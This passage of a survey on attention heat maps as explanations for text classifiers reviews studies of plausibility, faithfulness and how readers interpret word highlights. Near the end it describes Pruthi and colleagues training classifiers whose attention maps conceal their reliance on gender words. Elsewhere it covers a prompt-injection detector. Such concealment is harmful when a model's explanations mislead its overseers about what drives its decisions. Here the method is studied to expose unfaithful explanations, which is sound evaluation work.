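Here rᵢ is 1 for a highlighted word and 0 for any other, which makes this overlap a graded version of IoU. Suppose annotators marked only "slow", and β is 0.8 for "slow", 0.3 for "sequel" and 0.1 for each of the other three tokens. The overlap is then 0.8 / (1.4 + 1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

The last term replaces the human rationales with a heuristic map h, such as the word-similarity rule for sentence pairs, and measures how far attention diverges from it:

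divergence = Σᵢ hᵢ (log hᵢ − log αᵢ)

The divergence is 0 when the two maps are identical and large when attention gives little weight to a word that the heuristic scores highly. For reviews and social media posts, the heuristic scored nouns, verbs and adjectives by how often annotators had highlighted them, so it still relied indirectly on human rationales.

### Effects on plausibility and accuracy

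Training on human rationales made attention more plausible on all three datasets, e-SNLI, HateXplain and Yelp-HAT. It did little harm to classification on HateXplain and Yelp-HAT but lowered performance on e-SNLI. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to the instruction that e-SNLI's annotators received about repeated words, because training on the annotators' highlights discourages the classifier from attending to those words. The match with human highlights stopped improving once λ reached about 0.06.

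The entropy term brought smaller gains in plausibility and was harder to control. On e-SNLI, the classifier's F-score fell from 0.815 to about 0.793 at a λ of 0.06. At this setting, in a pair where the first sentence describes children lying on a rug with wooden bricks and the second says that two children are on a rug, attention focused on "with" in the first sentence and "rug" in the second. The map was sparse, but "with" is not a plausible reason for the label.

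A network can also produce sparse attention without an entropy penalty. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) replaced softmax with functions that can give a word a weight of exactly zero, and accuracy hardly changed. They argue that the words with non-zero weights are a more faithful explanation because the others contribute nothing to the weighted sum. But their classifiers were recurrent, so the vector of a selected word may contain information from words with zero weight.

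Training with the heuristic map did not harm classification, but its effect on plausibility depended on the heuristic. On Yelp reviews, it improved plausibility more than training on human rationales did. On HateXplain, it made little difference, probably because the same word can be hateful in one post and harmless in another. The plausibility of the trained attention converged to the heuristic's score, an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.655 on Yelp and 0.522 on HateXplain. In effect, the network learned to reproduce the heuristic map, which a developer could have displayed without training anything.

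The depth of the encoder, the part of the network that turns words into vectors, mattered more than the choice of attention term. Nguyen and colleagues tested encoders with one, three and five recurrent layers. Deeper encoders classified texts better, but their attention was less plausible with all three terms, probably because each additional layer mixes more context into every vector, until the vectors for different words are hardly distinguishable to the attention layer. They therefore doubted that attention in deep transformers could be plausible, and their early experiments with BERT-like models were discouraging. They did not measure faithfulness, so their results don't show whether any of the three terms made the maps more accurate as explanations.

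### Convincing attention that missed the key word

Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, measured both plausibility and faithfulness after training attention on human rationales. Their recurrent classifier predicted how one person or thing in a sentence relates to another. For example, in "I respect my collaborator", the feeling is positive and the rationale is "respect". They trained the attention to spread evenly over the rationale's words and give no weight to the rest of the sentence.

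The two datasets were MPQA, which labels opinions, mostly in news articles, and GFBF, which labels whether one thing helps or harms another. When the classifier only had to identify the type of relation between two things, the training raised its accuracy from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA and from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF, so the rationales changed the model's decisions as well as its attention maps.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn and recorded which one lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words they had to check, going down the attention ranking, to reach this most influential word. They also added up the attention on the words ranked above it. In the averaged "sequel" map, if "sequel" is the most influential word, finding it takes two checks, because the full stop ranks higher with a weight of 0.30. A random ranking should have about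 0.5 of the attention above the most influential word.

| Dataset and attention | Words checked | Attention on higher-ranked words |
|---|---|---|
| GFBF, ordinary training | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| GFBF, 100 human rationales | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| GFBF, all human rationales | 2.02 | 0.10 |
| MPQA, all human rationales | 16.98 | 0.69 |

The GFBF results are for correct predictions. On this dataset, the training made attention far more faithful, and training with 100 rationales worked almost as well as using the full set. On MPQA, finding the most influential word took more checks when words were checked in order of trained attention than in random order.

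On MPQA, crowd workers nevertheless judged the trained attention the better explanation in 34.7% of about 700 comparisons and ordinary attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. They saw only examples that both models had classified correctly. A developer who relied on these ratings would have concluded that the trained maps were good explanations.

Zhong and colleagues suspect that the difference between the datasets comes from the length of the rationales, which average fewer than two words in GFBF and more than four in MPQA. In one MPQA sentence, the annotators marked "dissatisfaction over", although a model probably needs only "dissatisfaction". Training on this rationale gives "over" as much attention as "dissatisfaction".

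The length of the rationales may also have distorted the test. If two highlighted words express the same opinion, masking either one has little effect, and the word with the largest effect may be an unimportant one elsewhere in the sentence. The MPQA result shows that attention can satisfy human judges and still do badly on a test of faithfulness, but it covers only the trained attention, so it does not show whether training made faithfulness better or worse.

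### Changing the encoder instead

*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) improved both plausibility and faithfulness without human highlights, by training recurrent networks to give different words less similar vectors. When the vectors are similar, changing the attention weights has little effect on their mixture. For example, if two words have the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), attention weights of 0.9 and 0.1 produce (1, 0.08), and the reverse weights produce (1, −0.08), which is almost the same. If the vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the mixtures are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), which differ much more.

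Mohankumar and colleagues measured the similarity between vectors as conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors. Conicity is 1 if every vector points in the same direction. In ordinary recurrent networks, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77. They then added it to the loss, which lowered conicity to between 0.04 and 0.24.

| Dataset | Accuracy before and after | Correlation with gradients before and after | Samples where people preferred the new map |
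|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 95.6%, 95.4% | 0.55, 0.79 | 72.3% |
| Sentence pairs (SNLI) | 78.2%, 77.0% | 0.58, 0.51 | 62.2% |
| Question paraphrases | 78.7%, 78.4% | 0.19, 0.58 | 88.4% |
| Simple story questions | 99.1%, 100% | 0.56, 0.91 | 99.0% |

The change reduced accuracy more on the CNN question-answering dataset, from 63.1% to 58.2%. On Yelp, the share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% without a filter.

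Correlations with gradients are weak evidence of faithfulness. Mohankumar and colleagues also removed word vectors from the calculation, highest attention first, until the decision flipped. On several datasets, the new networks' decisions flipped after far fewer removals, so their highest-ranked vectors had more influence on the decision. Shuffling the attention weights also changed their outputs more.

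In another test, a second network selected a small set of words that was enough for the classifier to make its prediction. The new classifiers gave these words about 54% more attention on average than the ordinary ones did. On IMDB film reviews, for example, the words' share of attention rose from 0.47 to 0.76. This test is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with human rationales because it is based on words the classifier can use rather than words people would highlight.

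Plausibility and faithfulness probably improved together because the change removed a cause of unfaithful attention. On SNLI, however, people preferred the new maps even though these correlated less with gradients than the old ones did. The judges were computer science graduates, and all the networks were recurrent, so the results may not apply to other readers or to transformers.

### Hate speech and supervised transformers

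More recent studies have trained attention in transformers, often for hate speech detection, where moderators may want to see the reason for a decision. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, trained one of BERT's 144 heads to match the human highlights in HateXplain. They penalized the squared difference between the head's attention and the highlights, but only for posts that annotators had labelled offensive or hateful. The table compares their results with those of earlier models. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency indicate better faithfulness.

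| Model and attention | IoU-F1 | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network, ordinary | 0.167 | 0.278 | −0.001 |
| Recurrent network, trained on rationales | 0.222 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| BERT, ordinary | 0.130 | 0.447 | 0.057 |
| BERT, earlier training on rationales | 0.120 | 0.424 | 0.160 |
| BERT, one head trained on rationales | 0.539 | 0.417 | −0.013 |

Eilertsen and colleagues describe their explanations as more faithful, but the evidence is mixed. Compared with ordinary BERT, sufficiency improved but comprehensiveness fell slightly. The plausibility results are also mixed. IoU-F1 roughly quadrupled, but the area under the precision-recall curve, which needs no cut-off, fell from 0.778 to 0.753. The gain in IoU-F1 may therefore come partly from how many words the map highlights, not from a better ranking.

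The choice of which head to train also made little difference. All 12 heads in layer 8 reached an IoU-F1 between 0.528 and 0.551, and classification performance varied little. This makes it doubtful that the maps describe each head's usual role in the model. Even when the trained head produces a good map, the other 143 heads can still use different words. BERT can lose about 40% of its heads without noticeable harm, so the trained head may have little effect on the predictions. Removing that head and checking whether the predictions change would test this.

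Two of their examples illustrate the problem. One post compares refugees to rabid foxes in a chicken coop, and annotators labelled it hate speech. After training, the head's attention moved to the words they had marked. The model's probability for hate speech rose from 7% to 39%, but it still gave a higher probability, 60%, to the label "offensive". The other post used a reclaimed slur in a friendly way. The trained head put 99% of its attention on the slur, yet the model correctly classified the post as not offensive. A reader who saw only that map would probably expect the opposite label.

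On 7,000 Portuguese Instagram comments, the trained attention matched human highlights better than LIME explanations of the same kind of BERT model did (an IoU-F1 of 0.716 compared with 0.586). But removing the words that LIME highlighted damaged the prediction about twice as much, with a comprehensiveness of 0.909 for LIME and 0.454 for the trained attention.

In *Disagreeing Rationales*, Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of training on human rationales with the same English and Portuguese datasets. In one method, BERT first learned to predict hidden parts of a rationale and then learned the labels. On HateXplain, using every word marked by any annotator, rather than only words marked by a majority, raised this method's IoU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.495. Comprehensiveness fell from 0.479 to 0.421, and sufficiency worsened from 0.067 to 0.099.

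The rank correlation between IoU-F1 and comprehensiveness is about −0.3 across the ten English models in the main comparison and about 0.7 across the nine Portuguese models, where the most plausible model also has the highest comprehensiveness. With so few models, both correlations are very uncertain, but they don't support the idea that training for plausibility reliably improves faithfulness. Developers can also train attention to hide what a model relies on.

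Some researchers still measure only plausibility. *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026) says explicitly that it does this, and recommends evaluating plausibility and faithfulness separately. Others include faithfulness in the training. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes work that trains attention to do well on criteria such as sufficiency. This encourages the model to use the words it highlights, but a good sufficiency score is then partly a result of the training, so researchers need a different test to check the maps.

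## Combining attention with evidence about the model

Filters, heuristics and human rationales all add information about what people expect to matter. Developers can instead combine attention weights with other measurements of the same model, such as the lengths of its value vectors, its gradients, or the effect of hiding input words. These measurements can add information about the model, which editing a finished map cannot do.

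### The length of the value vectors

The simplest way to allow for value vectors of different lengths is to multiply each attention weight by the length of its vector. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this in 2020, in work described by Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*. Before a head's output joins the token's old vector, it passes through another learned matrix, which can stretch some value vectors and shrink others. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore measured length after this step:

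score of token j = αⱼ × ‖ṽⱼ‖

Here αⱼ is the attention weight, ṽⱼ is the value vector after the extra matrix, and the double bars stand for length. The calculation doesn't need gradients or ablation.

Weighting by length removes most of the highlighting from attention sinks. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that the first token received 63% of the attention on average, but only 15% after this correction. Deleting the first token from the display gives a similar picture, but it assumes that the token is unimportant, whereas the corrected score measures how much the token adds.

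But length is always positive, so the corrected map still does not show whether two vectors reinforce each other or cancel out. It also stops at the attention layer's output, so it does not show whether that output affected the prediction.

### Gradients and the chosen label

Gradients connect the attention weights to a particular prediction. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* combines them with relevance, a quantity that starts at 1 for the label to be explained and travels backwards through the network. Each layer divides the relevance among its inputs according to how much they contributed, and the total stays at 1. For every attention weight, the method then multiplies the relevance by the gradient of the label's score. It sets negative products to zero, averages the heads, and adds the identity matrix to account for the residual connection:

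A = I + average over heads of (gradient × relevance)⁺

The small plus sign means that only positive values remain. Finally, the method multiplies the tables of all the layers together, as attention rollout does.

Suppose one head in the "sequel" classifier gives "sequel" and "slow" a relevance of 0.3 each, and the gradients for the label "negative" are 2 and −1. The products are 0.6 and −0.3, so the map for "negative" colours "sequel" and leaves "slow" blank. A map for "positive" uses different gradients and may show the opposite. Rollout produces the same map for every label because it uses only the attention weights.

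Setting negative products to zero means the reader cannot tell whether a blank word had no effect or counted against the label. Still, gradients seem to help with wrong signs, judging by the faithfulness violation test, although the text models in that test were not transformers.

### Adding direction

Cunningham and Muça Cirone extend the length correction by including the direction of each value vector. If o is the output of the head, the contribution weight of token j is

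cⱼ = αⱼ × (‖ṽⱼ‖ / ‖o‖) × cos(angle between ṽⱼ and o)

The contribution weights of all tokens sum to 1, but individual weights can be negative. A negative weight means the token moved the output in the opposite direction. This invented example uses two-entry vectors, and for simplicity the other tokens get no attention.

| | full stop | sequel | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
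| Value vector | (−0.4, 0) | (3, 1) | (1.5, −1.5) |
| Weight × vector | (−0.2, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.3, −0.3) |
| Weight × length | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.42 |
| Contribution weight | −0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The weighted vectors add up to (1, 0). The full stop ranks first by attention and last by length, though its length score is still positive. Its contribution weight shows that it slightly reduced the output.

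For a layer with many heads, Cunningham and Muça Cirone compare each vector with the combined output of all the heads. Unlike in a plain average, a head that adds little to this output adds little colour to the map. A positive contribution weight means that a token reinforced the layer's output, but not necessarily that it supported the label, because later layers may use that output in any way or ignore it.

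Direction made a large difference to the contribution weights. Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how well simpler measures predicted these weights for all tokens except the first in Llama 3.1-8B. Attention alone explained 45% of the variation, attention and length together 58%, and attention and direction together 83%. These percentages indicate how far raw attention is from the contribution weights, but not which of the two is more faithful.

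To test faithfulness, they masked tokens in order of their scores in four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They first averaged each token's score over all later positions. In every layer, they set the value vectors of the highest-scoring tokens to zero and let the change carry through to the following layers. They then measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. They also masked the lowest-scoring tokens, which should raise perplexity only a little if the scores are faithful.

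On school mathematics problems, contribution weights did better than raw attention in both tests, for every model and at every removal rate. Raw attention was the worst of the four measures, and the length correction fell between it and contribution weights. The results on web pages were similar, apart from a brief deviation in one model. Cunningham and Muça Cirone plotted the perplexities but gave no table, so the size of the advantage is hard to state precisely.

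The test favours the new score because setting a value vector to zero removes exactly the quantity that contribution weights measure. A token with a very short vector can therefore hardly affect the result, however much attention it gets. Deleting words from the text would be a more independent test. The procedure also masks positions inside layers, where the vectors already mix information from many words. A developer would still have to combine the layers to get a heat map of the text, and the experiment did not test any way of doing so. The experiment also ignored the signs of the scores, so it provides no evidence that negative contributions are accurate.

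The main test also excluded attention sinks. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone allowed sinks to be masked, masking the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. By the usual logic of comprehensiveness, such a large effect should count in favour of attention, but they count it against attention because sinks carry no meaning. Both readings are reasonable, but they use "important" in different senses. A model may need a sink in order to work, even if the sink does not help explain why the model gave a particular answer.

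Their results also suggest that sinks may have a function. The first token's value vector was short, but it tended to point away from those of the other tokens. When they gradually shrank this vector to zero in most layers of Llama 3.1-8B, perplexity rose steadily. They think the sink cancels the combined effect of many small attention weights on irrelevant tokens.

### Consistency across layers

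Unlike the other methods here, the attention consistency score from Lan and colleagues uses only attention weights. It also assumes that an important token attracts strong attention in layer after layer. The method multiplies each layer's largest weight by 0.8, adds 0.2, and then multiplies the results across layers.

Suppose one token's largest weights in three layers are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, and another's are 0.9, 0.9 and 0. Both average 0.6. The first token scores 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68, or about 0.31, while the second scores 0.92 × 0.92 × 0.2, or about 0.17. The method therefore gives a higher score to tokens that receive steady attention across layers. But attention in a single layer may be enough for a model to use a word, and the score would then underrate that word.

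Lan and colleagues compared their method with rollout and with two methods that need more computation. AttnLRP passes relevance backwards through the model, and AtMan weakens the attention to one token at a time and measures the effect. In the table, the first column of numbers shows how highly each method ranked the part of a passage that answers a question. The second compares the damage from hiding the tokens ranked most and least important, up to 20% of the passage, so a higher number means a more faithful method. The last column comes from a separate test on news summaries.

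| Method | Ranking of the answer | Faithfulness | Words or word pieces per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.147 | 0.082 | 3.04 |
| AtMan | 0.315 | 0.055 | 1.66 |
| AttnLRP | 0.565 | 0.323 | 3.49 |
| Attention consistency | 0.601 | 0.315 | 5.69 |

Without any explanation method, the model produced 7.46 tokens per second. Rollout and AtMan ran out of memory or time on some texts, so their speeds cover only the texts they completed. Attention consistency also needed less memory than AttnLRP, about 18,000 megabytes compared with 24,100.

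The method was about as faithful as AttnLRP, so attention weights evidently contain more usable information than rollout extracts. When Lan and colleagues averaged the heads instead of taking the largest weight over them, the answer-ranking score fell only to 0.570, still far above rollout's, so taking the largest weight was not the main reason for the method's advantage over rollout. Multiplying each token's own weights across layers, without following every path between tokens, probably matters more.

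The answer-ranking scores somewhat overstate how well attention would locate an answer in practice. A model produces a new attention map for every token it writes, and Lan and colleagues used the map that marked the correct answer best. A user who does not know the answer cannot choose the map this way. In about 98% of cases, the best map came before the model began to write the answer, which suggests that the attention reflected a search for the information rather than just copying. Lan and colleagues also scored only the tokens of the passage. The start token would probably have ranked very high if they had included it, because it acts as a sink that attracts strong attention in most layers.

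### Learning how much each head counts

Attribution with Attention, or AT2 for short, uses experiments on the model to decide how much each head should count. Cohen-Wang and colleagues designed it for language models that write an answer from a given context. It works in four steps:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's answers. For each one, hide a random selection of tokens from the model's attention, with a 50% chance of hiding any particular token, and repeat this 32 times.
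2. Each time, record the probability that the model gives to a sentence of its original answer.
3. Find one coefficient per head, so that the weighted attention to the remaining tokens predicts these probabilities as well as possible.
4. For a new text, multiply each head's attention weights by its coefficient and add them up.

The score of a token is therefore

score of token i = Σₕ θₕ × aₕᵢ

where aₕᵢ is the attention from the answer to token i in head h, averaged over the tokens of the answer, and θₕ is the learned coefficient. The sum covers every head in every layer. To predict what happens when some tokens are hidden, the method adds up the scores of the tokens that remain. Training starts with equal coefficients, which give the plain average, and changes them to improve the predictions.

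In the two-head "sequel" example, the averaged map ranked the full stop first. If ablation showed that head A tracks the model's behaviour much better than head B, the coefficients might be 0.9 for head A and 0.1 for head B. "Sequel" would then rank first with a score of 0.39, ahead of "slow" at 0.27 and the full stop at 0.14, without any rule about punctuation.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues compared AT2 with plain averaging, gradients and direct ablation. They used three language models and 400 examples from each of six datasets, which covered news summaries, factual questions, and answers based on written reasoning. In one test, they removed the five highest-scoring parts of the text and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. In another, they repeatedly removed random parts and checked whether the scores predicted which removals would lower that probability most.

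AT2 consistently did better than plain averaging and gradients, and about as well as direct ablation, which repeats the experiment for every new text. Its advantage over averaging was especially clear for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did quite badly. For the question about the shortest field goal, AT2 and direct ablation both highlighted words related to the answer, while the top word in the averaged map seemed arbitrary. Cohen-Wang and colleagues presented the scores only as charts but gave detailed figures for the computation required.

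| Method | Cost before use | Cost per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | none | almost none if the weights are saved |
| Direct ablation | none | at least 32 runs of the model for similar quality |
| AT2 | about 64,000 runs | less than half a run |

If direct ablation takes 32 runs per explanation, AT2 uses less total compute after about 2,000 explanations. AT2 therefore suits a company that explains thousands of answers a day, but direct ablation is better for someone checking a few decisions.

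Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to shorten the context for questions whose answers depend on two of several passages. When they kept only the passages that AT2 ranked highest, the model answered better than with the full context. The gain was larger than when they chose passages by plain averaging or by 32 direct ablations. This evidence is useful because AT2 was trained on a different measure, although a passage can help a model answer correctly without having influenced its original answer.

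AT2 and ablation can disagree on a particular text even when average results are good. In one randomly chosen example, the model had to say which of two magazines closed first. AT2 highlighted a single short fragment about one magazine, while direct ablation highlighted dozens of fragments. The ablation map may have been wrong, since 256 random removals are few for a context with so many tokens.

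### What the coefficients leave out

AT2's measure of importance depends on the ablation used in training. Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained it by hiding tokens from attention and also evaluated it by ablation. Since faithfulness scores can change greatly when researchers replace words instead of deleting them, coefficients learned with one method may score worse under another. Hiding half the tokens also leaves a badly damaged text, and a head that matters in such texts may matter less in ordinary ones.

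The scores add up, so they cannot represent words whose effects depend on each other. If a context states the same fact twice, hiding either sentence alone may have no effect, while hiding both removes the answer. No pair of fixed scores can predict all three results. Attention also reflects every word the model was likely to produce. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns a probability of 0.5 to "cat" and 0.4 to "dog". It probably attends to evidence for both, so a map meant to explain "cat" may also highlight the evidence for "dog".

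The coefficients seem to transfer to new tasks better than one might expect. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that AT2 worked about as well when they trained it on a general collection of prompts as when they trained it on the task itself. However, they used separate training data for attributing answers to a context and for attributing them to written reasoning, and they learned new coefficients for each model. They did not test tasks such as translation or programming.

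One coefficient per head may also be too simple. In *Score d'influence et interprétabilité des Transformers*, Bouger (2026) studied a classifier that detects prompt injections, inputs meant to make a language model ignore its instructions. She scored each head by multiplying three numbers: how strongly its output pushes towards "malicious" or "benign", its share of the layer's attention output, and the layer's share of the total. One head in the last layer was among the strongest in both directions, depending on the input. Bouger's score can capture this change, which a fixed coefficient cannot, because she calculates it separately for every text. However, it ranks heads and does not produce a heat map of words.

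Bouger's ablation results give only modest support to the combined score. Removing the six heads with the highest combined scores on correctly detected attacks lowered the classifier's F1 by 0.014, compared with 0.009 for heads chosen by push alone. When heads were chosen on correctly accepted benign prompts, the drop was smaller for the combined score (0.009) than for push alone (0.015). All of these drops are small, and Bouger suggests that other heads compensate for the missing ones.

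Even accurate scores would show only which words affected the answer. If a map colours the distances "27", "21" and "25" in the football report, it does not show whether the model compared them to find the smallest or picked one in some other way.

### Plausibility was rarely measured

Most of these studies tested only faithfulness. Cunningham and Muça Cirone, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, and Bouger did not compare their scores with human rationales. For text, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* tested only plausibility, by measuring whether a method finds the excerpt that people marked as the reason for a decision. For images, the paper also removed pixels in order of their scores, which is closer to a test of faithfulness.

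Cohen-Wang and colleagues used questions about several passages, with labels for the two that contain the answer. From these labels they calculated the best performance that shortening the context could achieve, but they could also have measured plausibility by counting how often AT2 ranked those two passages first. They do distinguish between a source that influenced an answer and one that supports it. A model may answer from memory while a passage in the context happens to contain the same fact. A reader would then find a citation to that passage convincing even though the model did not need it.

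Lan and colleagues came closest to measuring both plausibility and faithfulness on the same texts. In place of a human rationale, they used the position of the correct answer, which is where most people would expect the highlighting to be. AttnLRP and attention consistency did well on both measures. AtMan was better than rollout at marking the answer (0.315 compared with 0.147) but slightly worse on faithfulness (0.055 compared with 0.082). The difference in faithfulness is small enough to be uncertain, but a developer who checked only whether the maps marked the correct answer would have missed it.

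## How lay readers interpret and rely on word heat maps

A heat map can be faithful to the model and still mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a map of "the sequel was slow" colours "sequel" more strongly than "slow". A lay reader, someone without training in machine learning, may misread the colours and think "slow" scored higher. People who read the colours correctly may still be wrong to conclude that "sequel" decided the label, because averaged attention does not always describe what a classifier did. If the label is wrong, a map that makes sense to readers may persuade them to accept the label.

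These errors need different remedies. A clearer display can help people read the scores, but it cannot make the scores faithful. Even someone who correctly reads a faithful map may overlook a wrong label. Most experiments on these errors used heat maps of random scores or scores from methods such as LIME and SHAP, so they concern word heat maps in general. The evidence on real attention weights comes from a few very small groups of readers.

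### Misreading the colours

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people interpret heat maps accurately. They showed 50 crowdworkers the same 150 short sentences from English reviews. They presented the colours as the explanation of a sentiment classifier, but chose every colour at random, separately for each participant. For each sentence, participants rated from 1 to 7 how important they thought one particular word was to the model, which produced 7,500 ratings in total.

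When the colours are random, a word's length and meaning are unrelated to its score. If people read the map as intended, only the colours should affect their ratings. Schuff and colleagues fitted a statistical model that estimates the effect of each feature of a word while controlling for the other features and for differences between participants.

Colour had by far the largest effect on how important participants rated each word, so they broadly understood the map. But several irrelevant features also changed the ratings. Longer words got higher ratings up to about eight letters, after which ratings fell. Schuff and colleagues suspect that ratings rose at first because longer words have a larger coloured background. Words in long sentences got lower ratings. Ratings also rose gradually over the 150 sentences, so a first-time reader may interpret a colour differently from someone with practice.

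Participants gave words with a strong positive or negative meaning higher ratings than their colours justified. This is a form of belief bias, in which people judge an explanation by what they already think. Schuff and colleagues believe that participants partly replaced a hard question, which words influenced the model, with an easier one, which words would influence them. One participant rated a red full stop only 3 because they could not see why it would be important.

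Readers may treat attention sinks in the same way. If the developer leaves the full stop in the "sequel" map, some people will discount it without being told to. That would do little harm if the full stop had no effect on the label. But the same habit would lead them to discount "via mobile" in a review where those words decided the label, and they would miss the fault that the map exposed.

Schuff and colleagues ran two more experiments. One used random colours on German sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. The other used real scores from integrated gradients on English reviews. The table shows which features had a statistically significant effect on the ratings.

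| Feature | English, random colours (50 people) | German, random colours (25 people) | English, integrated gradients (60 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sentence length | Yes | Yes | No |
| Number of sentences already seen | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rank of the word's colour in its sentence | Yes | No | Yes |
| Positive or negative meaning | Yes | Not tested | No |

Word length was the only factor that had an effect in all three experiments. The effect of a word's meaning did not reappear with integrated gradients, so the evidence that belief bias changes how people read colours is weaker than the evidence about length. However, the experiment with integrated gradients collected only about 3,000 ratings of ordinary heat maps. Real scores also tend to be high for words like "horrible", which probably makes it harder to separate the effects of colour and meaning.

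The same 60 people also saw bar charts, with a bar for each word drawn apart from the text. These charts give every word the same amount of space, and the effect of word length disappeared. Most of the other distortions remained. People still judged a word by its rank in the sentence, although Schuff and colleagues had expected the fixed top and bottom of each bar to prevent this.

They also used the results of their first experiment to correct the colours, strengthening them for words that people were likely to underrate and weakening them for words that people were likely to overrate. With the corrected maps, ratings no longer changed gradually during the experiment, but word length distorted them as badly as before, in a different way.

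### Neighbouring words and edited maps

A word's neighbours can change how important it looks. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) used much the same method with 150 Wikipedia sentences and a supposed fact-checking model. In one experiment, 64 people rated randomly coloured words, and in another, 36 people rated words coloured according to SHAP values.

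The effect of a neighbouring word's colour depended on whether the two words belonged together, as "New" and "York" do. With random colours, the more strongly the left word in such a phrase was coloured, the more important the next word seemed. A strongly coloured "New", for example, raised the rating of a moderately coloured "York". But a strongly coloured word made an unrelated word beside it seem less important.

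With SHAP values, by contrast, the word to the right in a phrase pulled the rating towards its own colour if the rated word was pale, and pushed it away if the rated word had a medium colour. Jacovi and colleagues suggest that this is because SHAP values of nearby words depend on each other. They call the study only a "proof of existence". It shows that neighbouring colours can change what people see, but not how they will in another display.

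Neither research group tested smoothed or merged maps, but their results suggest how such edits might affect readers. Smoothing makes neighbouring colours more similar, so unrelated words should push each other's ratings apart less. Within a phrase, however, readers may already blend the colours. If so, smoothing would lead them to attribute even more of the score of "New" to "York".

Merging a phrase into a single block gives all its words the same shade, so readers can't misread differences between them. But readers may conclude that every word in the block mattered. If the effect of word length extends to phrases, a long block will also look more important than a short one with the same score.

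Comments from Schuff and colleagues' participants also point to problems with rescaling and thresholding. Some participants said they rated a word by comparing its shade with the others in the sentence. If a developer rescales nearly equal scores to fill the full colour range, these readers will probably see large differences between them. Other participants treated a very pale word as fundamentally different from one with no visible colour. For them, removing low scores would make words that mattered a little seem not to matter at all.

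### Medical experts and averaged attention

Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025), in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, tested the usual kind of aggregated attention map. They worked with Epistemonikos, a non-profit platform that physicians use to find medical research. XLNet, a transformer, sorted article abstracts into five types, such as systematic reviews and randomised trials. The map showed the attention weights from XLNet's last layer, averaged over the heads.

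Five medical experts from different specialties each labelled 200 articles. They saw the abstracts as plain text, with coloured backgrounds, with darker and lighter lettering, or with a bar under each word. After each article, they rated from 1 to 5 how helpful the highlighted words and the model's predicted probability had been.

The experts did not find the highlights very helpful. Average ratings peaked at around 3, and many were much lower. For example, coloured backgrounds averaged 2.58 and bars 1.75 for systematic reviews. The experts rated the predicted probability as more helpful, with an average above 4 for every type of article, whichever display accompanied it.

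Bars were the least popular way to show attention, even though people can generally compare lengths more precisely than shades of a colour. Bars also removed the word-length effect in the experiment with crowdworkers. The medical experts, however, reported more frustration with bars (49.4 on a standard workload questionnaire) than with coloured backgrounds (30.3) or plain text (27.8). A developer may therefore have to choose between a display that people read more accurately and one that they are willing to use.

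These results need a lot of caution because only five people labelled the 1,000 articles. One person who disliked bars could have changed the averages considerably. Answers to the workload questionnaire varied so much that most differences between the displays could be due to chance.

The participants were also medical experts. They may have known little about machine learning, but they knew what a randomised trial looks like and could compare the highlights with their own judgement. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a paper on language models' explanations of themselves, argues that plausibility depends on this kind of expertise. A lay person may be convinced by technical vocabulary in a medical explanation that a doctor would recognise as flawed. Readers without medical training might therefore have rated the same maps more generously.

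Carvallo and colleagues measured how helpful the maps seemed to the experts, not whether the experts read them accurately or whether the maps were faithful. The experts may have rated the maps low because the maps were uninformative, since XLNet's last layer may favour punctuation, as BERT's deep layers do. But the probability came from a model that had classified about 97% of test articles correctly, so it was likely to be useful.

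### Taking the map for the model's reasoning

In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) showed people attention maps that hid what the model was using. Their classifiers used short biographies to predict whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and the researchers removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians to encourage the classifiers to use gender. A recurrent classifier was 96.4% accurate, compared with 93.3% without access to words such as "she" or "Mr".

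They then trained a new classifier with an extra penalty:

loss = classification loss − λ × log(1 − attention on gender words)

The penalty is zero if gender words get no attention and grows as they get more. With this penalty, the share of attention on gender words fell from about 50% to less than 0.1%, while accuracy stayed at 96.4%. The classifier could not have stayed that accurate without gender information, so it must still have been using it.

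In a related task, Pruthi and colleagues tested how a model can use words that receive almost no attention. They trained a recurrent network to identify a person's gender from pronouns while assigning them almost no attention, and then set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero. The network still classified more than 99% of the texts correctly, because the vectors of nearby words already contained the information.

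Three graduate students who did not know about the research then looked at 50 highlighted biographies for each of three classifiers. For each biography, they said whether they thought gender had influenced the prediction. After each set of 50, they rated from 1 to 4 how well the highlights captured what influenced the model's predictions.

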